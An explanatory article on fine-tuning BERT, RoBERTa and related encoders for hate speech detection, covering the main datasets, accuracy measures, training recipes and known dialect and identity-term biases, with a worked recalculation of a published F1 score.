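# BERT, RoBERTa and similar pre-trained models in hate speech detection, and their known biases

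## The task, the datasets and the measures

Hate speech detection is the automatic identification of posts that attack people because of the social group they belong to. Social media companies use it to find posts to remove or send to a human moderator, and researchers use it to estimate how much abuse circulates online. Since 2019 much of the work has relied on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and on similar models such as Facebook's RoBERTa. These models first learn general patterns of English from large amounts of unlabelled text, and developers then train them further on posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Researchers have documented two biases in the resulting classifiers. They flag posts in African American English more often than other posts, and they tend to treat words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", as signs of hate in themselves.

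Hate speech detection is a text classification task, in which a program assigns each text to one of several fixed categories. The program needs a considerable number of labelled examples to learn how (Madukwe, Gao and Xue, 2020, *In Data We Trust*). The categories vary a good deal between datasets. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and counted 34 with a yes-or-no label, 24 with several mutually exclusive classes and 54 with a hierarchy, which usually starts with a yes-or-no label and then adds the type or target of the abuse.

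### What the labels mean

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. This is close to the definition behind HateCheck, a widely used set of test cases, as paraphrased in *To Jev or Not?* (2026). Abuse without such a target does not count under this definition. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026), in *MexHat*, gave their annotators the United Nations wording for what makes a group "protected", which lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and "other identity factor". Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, compared the UN definition with those of five large platforms and several other bodies. All the definitions combined a protected target with hostile content, but they differed in their emphasis on dehumanising language, calls for exclusion and incitement to violence. Of the 135 datasets in their survey,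 Wang and colleagues found 23 whose creators reported no definition.

Related labels are broader than "hate speech". "Offensive" and "abusive" cover rude or hurtful language whether or not it targets a group. "Toxic" is the label used in the Wikipedia data described below. *Kaggle: Detect toxicity* (2019), a write-up of a competition on the data science site Kaggle, gives the usual definition, that a comment is toxic if rudeness, disrespect or anything else about it would probably make someone leave the conversation.

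Hate speech differs from offensive, abusive or toxic language in that it targets a protected group. *THOS* (2023), a dataset of tweets with separate labels for hate and offence, gives the example that making fun of somebody's sunburn is not hate speech, while joking about other people's skin colour often is. Adding a swear word to the sunburn joke may well make it offensive, abusive and toxic, but not hate speech, because sunburnt people are not a protected group. A polite post saying that people of a certain skin colour should stay off the beach is hate speech, even though it contains no offensive word. Such cases are common in the *THOS* data, where about 55% of the tweets labelled as hate contained no offensive language.

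"Offensive" and "abusive" are much harder to tell apart. The literature review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats offensive language as the broader category, because abuse implies intent. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues nearly reversed this in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), telling annotators that offensive language is meant to insult a target, whereas abusive language may simply show intense emotion. To test whether people could apply such distinctions, they had between 10 and 20 crowdworkers label each of 88 tweets that an earlier round had marked as inappropriate, choosing among offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. The workers mostly disagreed, and votes for "offensive" and "abusive" tended to fall on the same tweets. Founta and colleagues merged those two labels with "aggressive" and dropped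 cyberbullying, which involves repetition that a single tweet cannot show. They kept "hateful" because votes for it did not correlate with votes for any other label. With the shorter list, at least four of five annotators agreed on almost 70% of a test sample.

### Four recurring datasets

A handful of English datasets turn up again and again in this research, three from Twitter and one from Wikipedia.

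Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, searched Twitter for 17 terms over two months. Some were slurs, and others were topics that tended to attract abuse, such as "immigrant" or "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants received many sexist tweets. The search returned 136,052 tweets. They labelled 16,914 of these as racism, sexism or neither, using an 11-point checklist drawn partly from critical race theory. A gender studies student then reviewed the labels. Most disagreements concerned sexism, and nearly all her changes moved a tweet to "neither". All 1,972 tweets in the racism class came from only nine users.

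In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) tried to stop classifiers from confusing hate speech with ordinary swearing. They started from Hatebase, a public lexicon of words that internet users had reported as hate speech, found 33,458 accounts that had used those words, and downloaded the accounts' 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets containing a lexicon term. At least three workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and the majority vote determined the final label. The workers were told that no single word, however offensive, made a tweet hateful, whereas a sexist or racial slur was enough under Waseem and Hovy's checklist. The workers usually treated racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as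 only offensive.

Founta and colleagues tried to build a sample that was more representative of Twitter. They collected 32 million tweets from the site's public 1% stream between March 30 and April 9, 2017, and drew most of their sample from it at random. Because abusive tweets are rare, at between 0.1% and 3% of the total depending on the label, the team filled one eighth of the sample with tweets that had strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from a list of offensive terms. Five CrowdFlower workers judged each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. Almost half the workers gave Venezuela as their country and about a tenth the United States, which matters because the task depends on understanding American slang.

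The fourth source is the archive of Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, sampled comments at random and added a larger set that users wrote around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. By majority vote, 0.9% of the random comments did, compared with 16.9% of the blocked users' comments. Jigsaw, the Google unit where two of the three researchers worked, later annotated comments from the same archive for toxicity and five subtypes: severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. Of these, only identity attack is close to hate speech. Dixon, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used toxicity labels on talk-page comments for an early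 study of bias, and Jigsaw trained its public scoring service, Perspective API, on data of this kind. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. The service will run until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

| Dataset | Size | Classes |
|---|---|---|
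| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | racism 11.7%, sexism 20.0%, neither 68.3% |
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | 24,783 tweets | hate 5.8%, offensive 77.4%, neither 16.8% |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets, later about 100,000 | hateful 7.5%, abusive 11%, spam 22.5%, normal 59% (shares of single judgments in the first version) |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 115,737 comments | attack 11.7%, no attack 88.3% |
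| Wikipedia, toxicity | 159,571 training and 63,978 test comments | toxic or not, plus the five subtypes |

The toxicity counts come from TensorFlow's online catalogue of datasets. The other sizes are less certain because two of the Twitter teams first published only tweet IDs. Other researchers had to download the tweets again, and they could not retrieve those that users had deleted or that belonged to closed accounts. By June 2020, Madukwe and colleagues could retrieve 18,943 of Founta's 80,000 tweets and none of Waseem and Hovy's original batch. That year Founta's team released the full text of an enlarged version, *Public Dataset for "Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior"* (2020), with about 100,000 tweets, some of them duplicates. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have used different tweets.

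Researchers usually collect hate speech data through keyword searches, as they did for 73 of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues. This affects how well a classifier trained on the data handles posts collected in other ways.

### Measuring accuracy

All these datasets are lopsided, with hate a small minority, and this makes some measures of accuracy misleading. Take an invented test set of 1,000 posts, of which annotators labelled 100 as hateful. A classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a chosen threshold. The result is a confusion matrix:

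| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, here 60 of 150, or 0.40. *Recall* is the share of hateful posts that the classifier caught, 60 of 100, or 0.60. A lower threshold generally raises recall at the cost of precision. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

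F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48

The same calculation for the harmless class gives a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.93. Two common measures combine the F1 scores of the classes into one number. Macro F1 is their unweighted average, 0.70. Weighted F1, 0.88, weights each class by its size, so the harmless class makes up nine tenths of the result. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is 0.87. A program that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 0.90, and a weighted F1 of 0.85, but its macro F1 would be only 0.47.

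An overall F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was averaged. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their 2017 classifier, a logistic regression that predates BERT. Its precision on the hate class was 0.44 and its recall was 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. With one of the three classes that low, a macro average could not exceed 0.84, so the 0.90 must reflect the large offensive class.

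Some studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. A high AUC does not guarantee that any particular threshold works well.

The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, is the measure that matters for people who write such posts. In the example, it is 90 of 900, or 10%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged posts that are harmless, which is 90 of 150, or 60%.

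The false positive rate also gives one meaning of fairness. Suppose that 300 of the 900 harmless posts are in AAE and the other 600 are in White-aligned English, meaning tweets whose wording a statistical model associates with mostly white US neighbourhoods. If the classifier flags 54 of the first group and 36 of the second, the rates are 18% and 6%. The overall figure of 10% hides the fact that one group's harmless posts are three times as likely to be flagged. A classifier is fair in this sense if

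P(flagged | harmless, AAE) = P(flagged | harmless, White-aligned)

Equality of odds, a stricter standard, also requires equal recall across groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) applies a similar definition to toxicity classifiers.

Measuring false positives requires knowing which posts are harmless. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, had no such labels for their AAE and White-aligned tweets, so they compared the share of all tweets that a classifier flagged in each group. A gap between these shares could partly reflect real differences in what people wrote. Using labels can also distort a comparison if annotators misjudge one dialect more often than the other, because harmless posts that they mark as offensive are left out of the false positive calculation.

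### Methods before BERT

The simplest detectors were word lists, which flagged any post containing a listed term, perhaps allowing for misspellings. Every tweet in the 2017 Davidson sample contained a term from the Hatebase lexicon, yet the annotators judged only about 5% of them hateful, partly because the lexicon included words like "bird" and "charlie". Lists also miss hate in polite language. Later classifiers split each post into n-grams, which are runs of a few consecutive words or characters, and learned from labelled posts how much weight to give each one for or against each class. Waseem and Hovy's logistic regression reached an F1 of about 0.74 with character n-grams and 0.65 with word n-grams. Wulczyn and colleagues also found that characters worked better, and attributed this to character n-grams' robustness to creative spelling. But some of the strongest signs of racism in Waseem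 and Hovy's model were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim", words that anyone needs to discuss the religion.

Neural networks came next, according to *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020). They commonly started from word vectors, lists of numbers that programs such as word2vec and GloVe had computed from large text collections so that words with similar uses had similar numbers. A convolutional network then detected useful patterns in short stretches of the post, or a recurrent network such as an LSTM processed it word by word. Several of these systems beat the n-gram baselines. But each word had one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence. "Gay" had the same vector as an insult and in a man's description of himself, so the network had to learn the difference from a few thousand labelled tweets.

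## How BERT and RoBERTa are made into hate speech classifiers

BERT is an *encoder*, a neural network that turns text into vectors and does not generate text. The vector it gives a word depends on the sentence the word appears in. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) call the first stage of training, on unlabelled text, *pre-training*. This stage is expensive, but Google did it once and released the resulting model. The second stage, *fine-tuning*, uses labelled examples and takes at most a few hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

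The process is easiest to follow from the end, by taking one post through a classifier that already exists.

### From a post to a score

The example in this section is an invented post, "Proudest gay dad alive", which a classifier labels as hate, offensive or neither, the three classes of the 2017 Davidson dataset. The sizes below are for BERT-base, the smaller of BERT's two main versions, with 12 layers and about 110 million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*.

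The program first splits the post into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are in the vocabulary whole, while rarer words are split into smaller pieces. For illustration, the tokens here might be "proud", "est", "gay", "dad" and "alive". This lets BERT process a misspelt or disguised slur that did not appear in its training data, but perhaps only as a string of fragments that mean little on their own. The program also adds a classification token, called CLS, at the front and a separator token at the end.

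Each token then gets a vector of 768 numbers, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the post, and one for which of two sentences it belongs to. The third is there because BERT can also compare pairs of sentences, and in a single post it is the same for every token. At this stage, "gay" has the same vector in every post where it appears in the same position.

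That changes in the 12 layers, through a calculation called *attention*. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter ones: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the query, 64 in BERT-base, and the sum runs over all tokens in the post, so the weights for one token add up to 1. The layer then takes the weighted average of all the tokens' values, processes it further, and adds the result to the token's old vector. Suppose "gay" gives a weight of 0.4 to "dad" and 0.3 to "proud", so that its new vector draws heavily on both. In a post that uses "gay" to insult a referee, the word would draw on different neighbours and get a different vector. Each layer does 12 such calculations in parallel,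 and the next layer starts from the results.

BERT and RoBERTa represent each word according to its context, which is their main advantage over the fixed vectors of word2vec and GloVe. But that context is limited to the text of the post. *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2021) points out that the available datasets lack the setting in which a message appeared. A classifier trained on them usually has no information about who wrote the post or what it was replying to.

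The CLS token goes through the same layers, and its final vector, again 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the whole post. A *linear layer* turns this summary into one raw score per class. It has 768 weights for each class, multiplies each number in the summary by the matching weight, and adds up the products. The *softmax* function then converts the raw scores into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. With invented scores:

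| Class | Raw score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| Offensive | 0.4 | 1.49 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.36 |
| Total | | 7.53 | 1.00 |

The classifier picks the most probable class, so it wrongly labels this post as hate. A yes-or-no classifier works the same way with two classes. Its score is the probability of the hateful class, which developers compare with a threshold.

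### How the labels change the model

Fine-tuning corrects such mistakes. For each labelled post, the training program computes the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If the annotators chose "neither", the loss is

−ln(0.36) = 1.02

If the raw scores had been −0.5, 0.3 and 2.5, the probability of "neither" would have been 0.86 and the loss only 0.15. The loss is zero when the correct class has a probability of 1.

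The program also calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each raw score. For softmax with cross-entropy, this is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. Here it is 0.44 for hate, 0.20 for offensive and −0.64 for neither. Training pushes each score in the opposite direction, so it pushes "neither" up, and pushes "hate" down about twice as hard as "offensive". The program traces these corrections back through the linear layer and all 12 layers of BERT, and adjusts every parameter slightly. Only 2,304 of the parameters, the 768 weights for each of the three classes, are new and start from random values. The rest start from their pre-trained values.

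The loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability, so it falls whenever the classifier gets better at predicting the annotators' labels, whether the improvement comes from the meaning of the post or from a word that happened to be common in the hate class.

To show the effect of fine-tuning BERT on an enlarged version of the Waseem and Hovy data, Mozafari and colleagues averaged each tweet's token vectors and plotted the results in two dimensions. Before fine-tuning, racist, sexist and other tweets were scattered in BERT's first four layers and somewhat clustered in the last four. Afterwards, the tweets formed tight clusters in the last four layers that matched their labels.

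### Pre-training on masked words

The 110 million starting values come from a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Devlin and colleagues took about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. They chose 15% of the tokens at random for BERT to predict and replaced most of these with a special mask token. Given "The team won the ___ after extra time", BERT produces a probability for each of the 30,000 pieces in its vocabulary, and the loss is the same cross-entropy as above. Nobody has to label the text, because the original tokens are the answers.

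The mask token never occurs in the posts used for fine-tuning, so a model pre-trained to predict only masked tokens might depend on it. Devlin and colleagues therefore masked only 80% of the chosen tokens. They swapped another 10% for random ones and left the last 10% unchanged, and BERT had to predict the original token in every case.

Predicting missing words trains BERT to use the words on both sides of a gap. The GPT model of the time could use only the words to the left, so its vector for "gay" in a post beginning "Gay people are" could not depend on what came after. This matters for hate speech because the group's name often comes before the attack.

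BERT was also pre-trained on a second task, next-sentence prediction. It used the CLS vector to predict whether the second of two passages had followed the first in the original text, as it had in half of the training pairs. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

Pre-training reduces the number of labelled posts that a classifier needs. A network that starts from random values has to learn from the labelled posts alone that "hate" and "despise" are similar, or that "not" reverses the meaning of what follows. BERT has already learned much of this from Wikipedia and books, so it mainly has to learn from the labelled posts which differences matter for the task.

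Mozafari and colleagues tested how much training data BERT needs by training classifiers on random fractions of the Davidson data, ten times for each fraction. With a tenth of the training set, about 2,000 tweets, a BERT classifier reached an F1 of almost 87%. The older Davidson method, which learns from n-grams and similar features, reached 72%. Its score rose to 83% with half the training data and then levelled off, while BERT's improved little with more data. If the 2,000-tweet sample kept the proportions of the full dataset, only about 115 of its tweets were hate speech. On the enlarged Waseem data, BERT's score was mostly stable once it had about 30% of the training set.

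### What RoBERTa changed

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and learns from the same fill-in-the-blank exercise. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, set out to repeat BERT's pre-training carefully, and concluded that Google had stopped much too early. Their version differs in several ways:

- It trains on 160GB of text instead of 16GB. The additions are news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and story-like web text.
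- It chooses new tokens to mask each time a passage comes up. BERT's training data had ten fixed versions of each passage, so each pattern of gaps came round about four times.
- It drops next-sentence prediction, which turned out to make little difference or to do slight harm.
- It processes about 8,000 passages per update instead of 256.
- Its vocabulary has 50,000 pieces built from bytes, the units in which computers store text. It can therefore represent any input, including emoji and unusual characters, without resorting to an "unknown" token.

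The team added some of these changes in stages, which shows roughly how much each contributed. The scores below are for the large versions of both models on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model | Text | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | books and Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa | books and Wikipedia | 100,000 | 89.0% |
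| RoBERTa | 160GB | 100,000 | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | 300,000 | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa | 160GB | 500,000 | 90.2% |

Most of the gain came before the team added more text. Better design explains only part of the result in the second row, because that model used larger batches and so went through about three times as many passages as BERT, despite making a tenth as many updates.

More pre-training may not help as much with hate speech as with MNLI. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024) took 84 copies of RoBERTa that other researchers had saved at successive points in its pre-training. They froze each copy's parameters and trained only a small classifier on top, using seven datasets of hateful or offensive text. The scores usually peaked at the second or third copy and then fell. Masud and colleagues suggest that a model which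 has not yet fully absorbed the syntax of edited English may suit noisy posts better. The early peak is surprising, and it may not occur with ordinary fine-tuning, which also adjusts the encoder and could adapt it to such posts.

Masud and colleagues also compared the original RoBERTa with versions pre-trained on text collected up to late 2022. Scores rose sharply on only three of the seven datasets, including the Founta data, where macro F1 rose by 25 points. They suspect that the newer models' pre-training data included those tweets. If so, the gain is a poor measure of how well the models would handle new posts.

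### A typical recipe

According to *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026), Mozafari and colleagues were among the first to systematically study fine-tuning BERT for hate speech detection. Their 2020 method is still a fair example of how researchers do it.

They started from the version of BERT-base that ignores capitalization. They removed user names, links, emoticons and punctuation from each tweet, shortened stretched words such as "yeeeessss", and split hashtags into ordinary words, so "#notsexist" became "not sexist". They used 80% of the tweets for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test, with the same mix of classes in each part. They did not add or remove tweets to balance the classes, in order to keep the data as realistic as possible.

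The training settings were:

- **Length:** 64 tokens. The program cut longer tweets and padded shorter ones.
- **Batch size:** 32 tweets per update.
- **Epochs:** 3, meaning three passes through the training set.
- **Learning rate:** 2e-5, or 0.00002. This controls the size of each adjustment.
- **Dropout:** 0.1. During training, the program switches off a random tenth of the values in each layer, which discourages the model from relying too much on any one of them.

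On the Davidson data this comes to roughly 1,900 updates, compared with a million in BERT's pre-training. The learning rate is also a fifth of the highest rate Google used then. Large steps on a few thousand tweets could erase much of what the model had learned from billions of words.

Other teams used similar settings. Devlin and colleagues also used batches of 32 and three epochs for their sentence classification tasks, and chose among four learning rates between 2e-5 and 5e-5. Caselli and colleagues used 100 tokens, five epochs and a rate of 1e-5. *problemConquero at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), an entry in a competition on detecting offensive language, fine-tuned RoBERTa with 64 tokens and a rate of 3e-5.

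That last team gave RoBERTa the raw tweets, and there is evidence that heavy cleaning reduces accuracy. In *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), BERT's accuracy on a combined dataset fell from 91.4% to 89.7% when the text was cleaned, and RoBERTa's fell from 92.5% to 89.4%. N-gram classifiers benefit when cleaning merges several spellings of a word into one, but a pre-trained encoder was trained on text containing punctuation and odd spellings and may get useful information from them.

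The results also depend partly on chance, because the new weights start from random values. Masud and colleagues kept BERT frozen and tried 15 combinations of starting values, pairing three sets for the classifier with five for BERT's own pre-training. Macro F1 ranged from 0.675 to 0.731 on the Waseem and Hovy data, and from 0.745 to 0.792 on the Davidson data. The classifier's starting values mattered more than BERT's. If a paper trained each model only once, a lead of two or three points may therefore be luck.

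### Four designs for the final layers

The plain design uses only the CLS vector from BERT's last layer. Mozafari and colleagues wondered whether this wasted information, since earlier layers tend to hold more general features of language and later layers more task-specific ones, and tweets differ greatly from the formal English of Wikipedia. They compared four designs, which they had introduced in *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019). In all four, training adjusted BERT itself along with the added layers.

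**Plain.** The CLS vector goes straight into a linear layer and softmax, as in the worked example.

Two extra nonlinear layers of 768 units each sit between the CLS vector and the output. Each applies leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked linear layers could compute only what a single linear layer can.

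**Bi-LSTM.** This design uses the final vectors of all the tokens, not just the CLS vector. A recurrent network processes them one at a time in both directions and passes its final state to the output layer. Word order, which BERT already takes into account, can therefore affect the result again at this stage.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes the outputs of all 12 layers of BERT. It detects patterns in windows of three vectors and keeps the strongest response from each layer. The output layer then combines these responses.

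The CNN did best on the Waseem data and tied with the bi-LSTM on the Davidson data. The extra nonlinear layers did worse than the plain design on both.

When Masud and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, however, a classifier with one hidden layer of 512 units usually beat a single linear layer. On the Waseem and Hovy data, it raised macro F1 from 0.66–0.69 to 0.73–0.76. The two results are compatible because ordinary fine-tuning can adjust BERT's vectors until a linear layer is enough to separate the classes. A frozen encoder's vectors cannot change, so the layers on top have to do more of the separating. Many later studies keep the single linear layer, which adds almost nothing to the size of the model and makes encoders easier to compare.

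### HateBERT and BERTweet

Wikipedia and books contain little of the slang and abuse found on social media. One remedy is *further pre-training*, which continues the fill-in-the-blank exercise on unlabelled text from a narrower source before fine-tuning.

HateBERT is the best-known example of continued pre-training in this field. Caselli and colleagues collected 1.49 million comments, written between January 2012 and June 2015, from Reddit communities that the site had banned for hosting offensive, abusive or hateful content. They continued BERT-base's pre-training on these comments for 100 epochs, or almost two million updates, without changing its vocabulary. This took 18 days on one GPU. To check that the model had changed, they gave it sentences with a gap to fill. For "Women are ___", the original BERT's top three completions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's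 were three insults about intelligence.

The name is a little misleading, because 1,465,531 of the comments, or 98%, came from a single community devoted to mocking fat people. The UN's wording does not include body weight among the protected characteristics, so most of this text is abuse but not hate speech in the sense used here. Caselli and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and had begun to collect more comments from other communities to correct it.

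Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and HateBERT in the same way on three datasets of English tweets. OffensEval, from 2019, has 14,100 tweets labeled for offensive language, which includes any profanity. AbusEval relabels the same tweets, counting only abuse of a person or group and not stray swearing. HatEval has 13,000 tweets labeled for hate speech against migrants and women. The table gives macro F1 scores. Where the training and test data come from the same dataset, each score is the average of five runs. For the other rows, they tested the best of those runs on a different dataset.

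| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | OffensEval | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| AbusEval | AbusEval | 0.727 | 0.765 |
| HatEval | HatEval | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | 0.545 | 0.547 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | 0.572 | 0.543 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 0.590 | 0.555 |

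When trained and tested on the same dataset, HateBERT scored higher than BERT each time. Its lead on OffensEval is smaller than the usual variation between runs, but its leads on AbusEval and HatEval are much larger than that variation. HateBERT's macro F1 of 0.516 on HatEval is still far below the 0.651 of the best system in the original competition. Its F1 was 0.645 on the hateful class, so it was about 0.39 on the harmless class.

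Caselli and colleagues conclude that HateBERT also transfers better to other datasets, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two of the six cross-dataset tests use the same tweets with different labels, and most of the gains are tiny. When the fine-tuning data was HatEval, HateBERT did worse than BERT on both of the other datasets. Both models did poorly on these because HatEval labels abuse of anyone other than migrants and women as harmless. After training on HatEval, BERT detected only 22% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval, and HateBERT 18%. Both models even scored higher on HatEval after training on AbusEval than after training on HatEval itself.

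Later comparisons also suggest that the benefit is modest. Masud and colleagues found that a general encoder with a more complex classifier on top could do as well as a specialised one, and question whether specialised models are necessary. *HP-BERT* (2025), a study of anti-Hindu tweets, fine-tuned several encoders on the same data; HateBERT reached 89.0% accuracy and RoBERTa 88.1%. Researchers have also tried to reduce dialect bias by further pre-training a model, AAEBERT, on tweets in AAE.

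Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2020), in *BERTweet*, trained a model of BERT-base's design from random initial values on 850 million English tweets, without any Wikipedia or book text. They replaced user names and links with placeholders and turned emoji into words, then trained the model using RoBERTa's procedure. Training took about four weeks on eight GPUs. HateBERT had to keep BERT's vocabulary, but starting from scratch allowed them to build a new one of 64,000 pieces from the tweets, so common slang is less likely to be split into fragments.

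BERTweet's developers did not test it on hate speech, but it did well on the most similar tasks they tried. For example, its F1 for detecting irony was 74.6, compared with 71.0 for RoBERTa-base and 73.2 for the much larger RoBERTa-large, although both RoBERTa models had trained on twice as much text. Replacing slang and misspellings with dictionary forms generally did not help any of the models, which is consistent with the evidence against heavy cleaning.

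### Newer encoders

Fine-tuning works the same way for encoders that came after RoBERTa. Microsoft's DeBERTa handles word order differently. BERT and RoBERTa add the vectors for a word and its position at the start, whereas DeBERTa keeps them separate and uses both when it computes attention, as *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) explains. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) introduced a third version, which also replaces the fill-in-the-blank exercise. A smaller network fills the gaps with plausible words, and the main model predicts whether each token is the original.

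This may help with hate speech, but the evidence is mixed. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several encoders on the same examples and tested them on four other datasets. The average F1 was 73.4% for BERT, 74.6% for RoBERTa and 77.5% for DeBERTaV3, which is also the largest of the three. But in *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 had almost the same macro F1 (0.902 and 0.903) on posts from Gab and Reddit, and RoBERTa was slightly more accurate on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

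ModernBERT returns to predicting masked words but hides 30% of the tokens instead of 15%. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues trained it on two trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific writing (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). It accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. To reduce computation, only every third layer computes attention across the whole text, while the others use a window of 128 tokens. On GLUE, a collection of general language tests, the base version averages 88.4, against 84.7 for BERT, 86.4 for RoBERTa and 88.1 for DeBERTaV3. Warner and colleagues did not test it on hate speech. The longer input could fit a whole discussion thread, but a single tweet rarely fills even the 64 tokens that Mozafari and colleagues allowed.

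## How accurate the fine-tuned models are

BERT classifiers set new records on several hate speech datasets soon after Google released the model, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than the headline scores made them appear. The main alternative is now large language models (LLMs), which generate text and can label a post from written instructions. In recent comparisons, the two have had similar accuracy.

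### Early gains over older methods

Mozafari and colleagues compared their four BERT designs with older classifiers on the Davidson data and on the enlarged Waseem data, which has 19,697 tweets. The older systems include a support vector machine (SVM), a classic method that fits a boundary between the classes. They give the scores as macro F1, in percent:

| Classifier | Waseem data | Davidson data |
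|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy's n-gram model, 2016 | 75 | |
| Davidson and colleagues' model, 2017 | | 84 |
| SVM, 2019 | | 77 |
| Neural network trained on several datasets, 2018 | 80 | 89 |
| CNN, 2017 | 83 | |
| CNN with a recurrent layer, 2018 | 82 | 94 |
| BERT, plain | 81 | 91 |
| BERT with nonlinear layers | 76 | 87 |
| BERT with a bi-LSTM | 86 | 92 |
| BERT with a CNN | 88 | 92 |

On the Waseem data, BERT with a CNN scored five points higher than the best older system. The lead came from the added CNN layers, since plain BERT scored 81, below two of the older networks. On the Davidson data, an older network scored highest. Mozafari and colleagues explain that its developers had merged the hate and offensive classes, which makes the task easier.

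### Recalculating an F1 score

Hate and offensive are also the classes that BERT confused most often. Mozafari and colleagues published a confusion matrix for BERT with a CNN on the 2,478 test tweets of the Davidson data, so anyone can recalculate the score of 92:

| Annotators' label | Predicted hate | Predicted offensive | Predicted neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 42 | 90 | 10 | 142 |
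| Offensive | 29 | 1,867 | 25 | 1,921 |
| Neither | 4 | 29 | 382 | 415 |
| Total | 75 | 1,986 | 417 | 2,478 |

The classifier labelled 75 tweets as hate and was right about 42 of them, so its precision on that class is 42/75, or 0.560. The annotators had labelled 142 tweets as hate, so its recall is 42/142, or 0.296. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.387. The same steps for the other classes give:

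| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.560 | 0.296 | 0.387 |
| Offensive | 0.940 | 0.972 | 0.956 |
| Neither | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.918 |

The two averages are then

macro F1 = (0.387 + 0.956 + 0.918) / 3 = 0.75

weighted F1 = (142 × 0.387 + 1,921 × 0.956 + 415 × 0.918) / 2,478 = 0.92

The paper calls its figure of 92 a macro average, but it matches the weighted average. The two averages differ widely because offensive tweets make up more than three quarters of the test set. A classifier that labeled every offensive and harmless tweet correctly, but labeled every hate tweet as offensive, would never detect hate speech. Its weighted F1 would be 0.92 and its macro F1 would be 0.65.

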